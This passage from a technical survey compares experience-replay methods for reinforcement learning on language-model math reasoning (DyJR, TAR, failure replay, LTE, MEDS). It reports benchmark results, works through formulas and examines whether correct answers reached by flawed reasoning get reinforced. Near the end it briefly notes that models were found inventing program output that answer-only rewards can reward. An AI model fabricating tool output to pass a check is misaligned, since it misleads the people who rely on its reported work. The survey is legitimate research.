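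Retirement also stops the replay of any flawed solutions stored for a question, but the flawed method stays in the model's weights.

### DyJR: stored solutions as an anchor

*DyJR* uses stored solutions to protect variety instead of rewarding them again. The name stands for Dynamic Jensen-Shannon Replay, after a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Each training step works as follows:

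1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 512 questions, and these 4,096 rollouts train it with GRPO as usual.
2. The program draws 512 correct solutions at random from a buffer that keeps nothing older than eight steps.
3. For each token in these stored solutions, it compares the current probability with the probability when the model wrote it. A penalty grows as the two move apart.
4. After the update, some of the new correct solutions enter the buffer. The program takes them first from questions with eight correct answers, then from those with seven, and so on until it has filled a quota. The quota is 20 per cent of the rollouts in the first 20 steps and 5 per cent afterwards.

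The stored solutions have no advantage and earn no reward. If u is a token's current probability divided by its old one, the penalty is u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2), which is zero when u = 1. Differentiating it gives an upward push of −u log(2u/(u + 1)) on the token's log probability. The table compares this with ExGRPO's push on a stored success, before multiplying by the advantage in ExGRPO or by DyJR's penalty strength of 0.05:

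| Current probability ÷ old probability | ExGRPO | DyJR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| 0.5 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| 1 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.58 |

ExGRPO makes a stored success more likely whenever the group contains a failure, even if the solution's probability has already risen. DyJR moves that probability back towards its earlier value, whether it has risen or fallen. Repeated replay under DyJR therefore cannot keep making the same solution more likely, though fresh rollouts can still reinforce flawed reasoning.

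The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base three times with each of four methods and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests. GRPO scored 29.8 per cent, RLEP 31.8, ExGRPO 32.6 and DyJR 34.1. ExGRPO's three averages were all between 32.4 and 32.8, which strengthens the case that it improves on GRPO. The paper chose checkpoints by their test scores, but the same training step was best for every method.

Single runs with other settings separate the choice of stored solutions from how training uses them:

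| Solutions admitted to the buffer | Replayed as successes | Used as an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Only from fully solved questions | 30.1% | 30.4% |
| From fully solved questions first, then harder ones | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Admitting solutions to harder questions had a larger effect than the anchor. This is a concern for reasoning quality, because successes on hard questions are the most likely to be flawed. Making the anchor five times weaker lowered the average score to 32.7, and making it four times stronger lowered it to 30.9. With an ordinary entropy bonus, the average was 29.7, about the same as with GRPO alone.

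To measure variety, the paper used GPT-5.6-sol, a language model, to sort 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by mathematical strategy. One problem is to find the number of digits in 8⁵ × 5¹⁰ × 15⁵. A solution can pair the twos and fives to get 243 × 10¹⁵, which has 18 digits, or use logarithms. The original model used an average of 2.6 strategies per problem, compared with 1.3 for the GRPO model and 2.2 for the DyJR model. The paper did not count strategies for ExGRPO or RLEP, so this comparison does not show whether replaying successes directly reduces variety.

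A second test used a model that had learned five styles of solution for writing database queries. Before reinforcement learning, the model used all five styles in 32 attempts at a question about 80 per cent of the time. After GRPO, it used only one style on 95 per cent of questions, whereas after DyJR it used at least two on 89 per cent.

### TAR: restoring solutions that are disappearing

DyJR protects solutions that the model generated in the last few training steps, while Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), by Li, Galhotra and Cardie, protects solutions that the model could already generate before reinforcement learning began.

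The original model first writes 128 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems. The program discards those with wrong answers and converts the rest into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. For each problem, it picks one solution at random, then adds the one least similar to it, then the one least similar to both. The memory bank holds up to three solutions per problem and does not change during training. For the larger of the two models tested, it contained 19,065 solutions to 6,554 problems.

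During training, TAR acts on a stored solution only if it has become less likely on average than it was under the original model. Let δ be the logarithm of a token's original probability minus the logarithm of its current one, and let b be the average of δ over the solution. The strength of the correction is

g = max(1 − e^(−b), 0)

Each token in the solution has a weight of max(1 − e^(−δ), 0), the fraction of its original probability that it has lost. Suppose a solution has three tokens, and the first token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 while the others have not changed. Then b is 0.23 and g is about 0.21. The first token has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0, so the whole correction goes to the first token. TAR raises that token's probability by supervised fine-tuning, alongside the normal GRPO update.

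The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent, for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | 0.5B, one attempt | 0.5B, any of eight | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.9 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 59.9 |
| GRPO | 24.8 | 45.4 | 37.9 | 60.2 |
| Stored solutions added to GRPO groups | 21.9 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| GRPO with constant imitation of stored solutions | 21.7 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 59.3 |
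| TAR | 24.9 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 61.1 |

On the smaller model, TAR was no better than GRPO with a single attempt, but it did better with eight. On the larger model, it scored 3.3 points higher than GRPO with a single attempt. Half of that gain comes from AMC 2023, where TAR solved 12 of the 40 problems and GRPO solved 8. TAR also produced more varied solutions than GRPO, generally even when only correct answers were compared.

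Li, Galhotra and Cardie counted a solution as forgotten if its total probability had fallen at least tenfold. This standard is strict for long solutions, because a 500-token solution counts as forgotten if each token becomes just 0.5 per cent less likely. With TAR, the model forgot at most 4 per cent of its correct solutions, including solutions outside the bank and solutions to new problems, whereas GRPO caused severe forgetting.

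The correction's gradual strength mattered. When TAR applied the correction at full strength to every stored solution, the larger model barely changed during training, and its single-attempt accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.5 per cent. It kept more variety than with normal TAR, mainly because it had learned less.

### Whether protecting variety also protects flaws

Both methods select solutions by their final answers, so they preserve solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning along with sound ones. Neither paper measures how many of its stored solutions are flawed. The strategy counts in *DyJR* can't be used to estimate this number, because they include coherent strategies that lead to wrong answers.

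TAR's bank could contain many flawed solutions, because 128 attempts per problem give more chances for a lucky answer than RLEP's 64. Choosing dissimilar solutions may make this worse. Suppose 5 of 100 solutions with correct answers are flawed and look unlike the rest. A random choice of three would include a flawed one about 14 per cent of the time, but a rule that picks the least similar solutions would probably include one almost every time.

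TAR could then work against an improvement in reasoning. If failures on 36/64 teach the model to stop striking out digits, a stored solution that uses this method on 16/64 becomes less likely. TAR responds as it would to the accidental loss of a good method, by making the flawed solution more likely again. DyJR would also resist the change, but only relative to the last eight steps, so the model could still abandon the method gradually.

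Protecting variety can also preserve sound reasoning. On hard problems where more of the successful solutions use flawed reasoning than sound reasoning, ordinary training can make the model lose the sound method. If the bank holds a sound solution, TAR can keep it available until the model can use it more often.

A process check could make TAR more selective. The bank is fixed, so a judge would need to check its 19,065 solutions only once, before training. Removing the solutions the judge rejects would stop TAR from restoring their flaws, but the judge could also mistakenly reject a rare sound method.

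## Replaying failed attempts

ExGRPO and RLEP both leave failed attempts out of their buffers. Storing failed attempts carries different risks from storing flawed successes. A flawed success passes the answer check, so training reinforces its bad steps. Training instead pushes the model away from an attempt that fails the check, which can also discourage the sound steps in that attempt and harm the model's other answers.

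### What a penalty does

Suppose a model reduces 16/64 to 8/32, then to 4/16, and then wrongly to 1/8. The first two steps are correct, but all three get the same negative advantage. *Learning from Failures* (2026) criticises GRPO for penalising failures uniformly, regardless of how much of the work is correct. In a fresh group, successful rollouts that share the first two steps make those steps more likely again. But a failure may be replayed without those successes, and each such replay makes the correct steps less likely.

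A second problem arises when the model has stopped making the stored mistake. Suppose a model answering 36/64 used to write 5/8 half the time but now does so only 1 per cent of the time. It usually strikes out the sixes and writes 3/4. Penalising the stored 5/8 lowers that answer's score and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a deliberately large step, the result is:

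| Answer to 36/64 | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9/16 (right) | 10% | 4.8% |
| 3/4 (sixes struck out) | 89% | 95.0% |
| 5/8 (the stored failure) | 1% | 0.2% |

The model had already almost stopped producing the old error. Penalising it halved the probability of the right answer, because the largest boost went to the most likely alternative, 3/4, which was also wrong. Fresh rollouts would counteract this by penalising 3/4, but replaying the old failure pushes the probability of 3/4 back up.

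An exact importance weight prevents most of the damage. The weight here is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the probability of the right answer falls only to 9.9 per cent. But the model then learns almost nothing from the replayed failure. Clipping has a similar effect, because the weight is far below the limit of 0.8.

Without such limits, replaying a failure repeatedly makes the problem worse. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* that replaying a success makes the next update from it smaller, while replaying a failure does not. For a choice among tokens, the update to the chosen token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A replayed success with p = 0.99 therefore gets 1% of the full update, while a replayed failure with p = 0.01 gets 99%.

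They also compare the total upward and downward pushes from a fixed set of stored data. If the upward pushes are larger, the model can settle at a stable point beyond the one that successes alone would give, which can improve performance. If the two are equal, the model generally keeps drifting. If the downward pushes are larger, there is no stable point. GRPO advantages sum to zero within each group, so the pushes from a buffer of whole groups are exactly equal, and adding any extra failures makes the downward pushes larger. The theorem assumes fixed data and advantages, so it does not apply directly to a buffer that keeps refilling.

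The proposed remedy, DRPO, keeps the full penalty on a failed action while that action is still reasonably likely under the model. Once the action's surprisal passes a threshold, the penalty shrinks exponentially as surprisal increases.

### Why replaying failures did not help RLEP

Zhang and colleagues tried replaying failed answers alongside RLEP's successes to see whether this would steer the model away from poor solutions. They report no measurable improvement over replaying successes alone, but give no figures. They explain that errors differ widely between models and stages of training, so penalising a varied collection of them does little for the current model.

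RLEP's design probably makes this mismatch worse. Its stored answers come from a model trained for 400 steps, while the second run restarts from the original model, which may make different mistakes. The test also covers only one model. Xu and Fang (2026) nevertheless make a similar argument about fresh failures. They say a few sampled failures are unlikely to cover the vast number of possible errors, and their method learns only from successes.

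### Which failures are worth keeping

Some failures seem to be more useful than others. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025), which gives failed attempts a step-by-step signal, reports that they help most when they are largely correct but cut short, or contain a local mistake, and less when they go wrong very early. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) uses groups with no successes, which ordinary GRPO ignores, and penalises their failures more heavily where the model is still uncertain and has plausible alternatives. The model solved more validation problems in the first 50 training steps, but later performed about the same as without this rule.

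*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each text a fixed target probability, as trajectory balance does, so repeated training on a failed attempt cannot keep lowering its probability indefinitely. Suppose the starting model solves a question 25 per cent of the time, and each text's original probability is multiplied by a reward factor of 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The results are then divided by 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25 so that they sum to 1, which gives each wrong text a target of about 31 per cent of its original probability. If a text's probability falls below its target, training raises it again.

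Keeping old rollouts in this buffer raised average accuracy by 1.87 points and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 3.72 points. The old rollouts included successes as well as failures, so the gain does not show that the failures helped.

Old successes can also do harm. The training of the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out stale responses only if they have a negative advantage. *CARM* (2026) compared this rule with one that also leaves out stale successes. Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.6 per cent on AIME problems when trained with the broader rule, against 60.3 per cent with the narrower one.

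### LTE: wrong answers as hints

LTE, short for "learning to reason from trial and error", uses failures to help the model find a success. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, describe the following procedure:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a question. If any succeeds, training continues as usual.
2. If all eight fail, the program collects the final answers from the attempts that finished within the length limit.
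3. It adds these wrong answers to the question as a hint and tells the model to avoid them without mentioning the hint. If some attempts were too long, it also asks for concise reasoning. If all were too long, it asks only for that.
4. The model makes eight more attempts with the hint.
5. Correct new solutions replace randomly chosen failures in the original group.
6. The update trains the model to write those solutions in response to the original question, without the hint.

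The program stores only a list of answers and uses it within the same training step. The model never imitates the failed reasoning. However, once a hinted solution enters the group, the remaining failures get negative advantages as usual.

The table shows the average percentage accuracy of the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on six mathematics tests. "Any of several" means at least one success in 4 or 16 attempts, depending on the test.

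| Method | 4B, one attempt | 4B, any of several | 8B, one attempt | 8B, any of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 56.8 |
| GRPO with extra attempts but no hint | 36.5 | 50.7 | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| DAPO | 44.5 | 59.7 | 45.4 | 60.6 |
| LTE | 39.6 | 55.6 | 49.0 | 66.8 |
| LTE with an entropy bonus | 46.0 | 61.5 | 49.6 | 67.6 |

Extra attempts alone helped little or did harm, so the gain over GRPO comes mainly from the hints. When Tang and colleagues removed the wrong answers from the hints but kept the request for concise reasoning, single-attempt accuracy on the larger model fell by 4.5 points. Removing only the request for concise reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points. On the smaller model, LTE beat DAPO only with the entropy bonus.

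LTE took about 30 per cent longer to train than GRPO. But even when its training was cut from 500 steps to 400 to match GRPO's training time, LTE scored 40.1 and 48.6 per cent on the two models, well above GRPO. LTE also kept reducing the number of training questions on which every attempt failed, while GRPO stopped making progress after about 150 steps.

LTE uses the same shaping formula as LUFFY and ExGRPO, w/(w + 0.1). Removing the formula from LTE slightly raised the smaller model's score, from 39.6 to 40.3 per cent, whereas removing it from ExGRPO caused a large drop. Shaping is therefore not essential to every method that trains on off-policy solutions.

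The hints could also produce more flawed successes. Suppose a model has no sound method and guesses evenly among ten plausible answers. If hints rule out five wrong ones, the chance of a lucky guess rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and the chance of at least one lucky guess in eight attempts rises from 57 to 83 per cent. LTE would then train the model on the reasoning that accompanied the guess. It gives hints only on questions the model has just failed eight times, where lucky successes are already a particular concern. Tang and colleagues checked only final answers, so they did not measure how often this happens.

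### A memory of repeated mistakes

Memory-enhanced dynamic reward shaping (MEDS) keeps a longer record of failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, designed it to discourage a model from repeating the same kind of mistake:

1. For each wrong rollout, the program takes the first token of the final answer and records the score that each of the model's last 14 layers gives it. This list of 14 numbers serves as a rough fingerprint of the reasoning.
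2. It adds the fingerprint to a memory for that question, which persists throughout training.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar fingerprints and decides how many groups there are.
4. The program lowers a new wrong rollout's reward according to the size n of its cluster. The penalty is α log(n + 1), up to a maximum of β.

The method uses the memory only to change the rewards of fresh rollouts and never trains on old texts again, so it avoids penalising text that the model no longer generates.

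For two of the three models tested, α was 0.1 and β was 0.2. With natural logarithms, a cluster of two gives a penalty of 0.11. The penalty reaches its maximum at seven, so an error that has occurred seven times receives the same penalty as one that has occurred 700 times.

Small penalties can have large effects because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 rollouts fail, with 12 in one large cluster and 4 in clusters of two. The rewards differ by only 0.09, but the four rarer errors get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the rarer errors more likely, which encourages exploration but also reinforces wrong answers. DAPO, which MEDS builds on, normally discards groups in which every rollout fails. If MEDS does the same, this problem would not arise.

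Liu and colleagues report these averages over five mathematics tests, in per cent:

| Model | One attempt, DAPO | One attempt, MEDS | Any of 128, DAPO | Any of 128, MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 | 52.5 | 80.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.6 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 84.6 |

The largest single-attempt gain, on Qwen3-1.7B, partly reflects a weak baseline, because DAPO had lowered the model's score below the 48.4 per cent it achieved before any training. MEDS added only 6 to 9 per cent to the reported training times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

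Grouping the errors seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues put every error on a question into one cluster, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.1 per cent, slightly below DAPO. But the method's usual clusters are crude. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort failed rollouts into 11 kinds of error, and the clusters matched that sorting on whether two rollouts belonged together for 61 per cent of pairs. Putting every pair together matched it for 45 per cent, so separating every pair would match it for about 55 per cent.

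### Can failures counter the snowball effect?

Neither LTE nor MEDS directly addresses correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. LTE gives no hint if even one attempt reaches the right answer, and MEDS stores only wrong rollouts in its memory. Learning from failures can weaken flawed reasoning only if that reasoning also produces wrong answers on other problems.

Replaying failures can help when a flawed method fails often. One such method simplifies fractions like 16/64 and 36/64, in which the last digit of the numerator is also the first digit of the denominator, by striking out the shared digit. There are 360 such fractions below 1 with two-digit numbers and no zeros, and the method gives the right value for only four of them. Failures in new attempts at the other 356 would strongly discourage the method. A buffer that stores only successes could keep reinforcing it by replaying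 the four correct cases, and adding failures would help to offset this.

In the earlier example based on the theorem of Wen and colleagues, 15 unsound solutions succeeded and 45 failed, and unsound reasoning became less likely only because of those failures. This is the best argument for storing whole groups. But the stored failures would need to resemble the current model's mistakes, or replaying them would bring back the problems with outdated penalties.

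Other flaws rarely cause failures. Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero usually gives the right answer, so failures on other problems would seldom discourage it. Such failures would not discourage an error that never affects the final answer.

Zhan and colleagues found invented program output in some flawed successes, but inventing output can also lead to wrong answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model had to find the smallest number with three different divisors that add up to 2,022. The answer is 1,344, since 1,344 + 672 + 6 = 2,022. The model wrongly assumed that the number could have only three divisors, which led to an equation with no whole-number solution. It then wrote a program to solve the equation and made up an output of 1,351. Penalising this rollout could discourage the model from inventing output, which is rewarded in flawed successes, but it would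 also penalise the correct algebra.

In the same example, MEDS put rollouts that made the same wrong assumption about divisors into two clusters, so it would not count them all as repeats of one mistake.

The error memory could in principle also help find solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If the fingerprint of a solution with a right answer resembled those in a large cluster of errors, the program could send the solution to a process check before storing it. Liu and colleagues did not try this, and their clusters are so crude that they would probably miss many flaws and flag many sound solutions. Neither they nor Tang and colleagues measured whether learning from failures made the reasoning behind right answers sounder.
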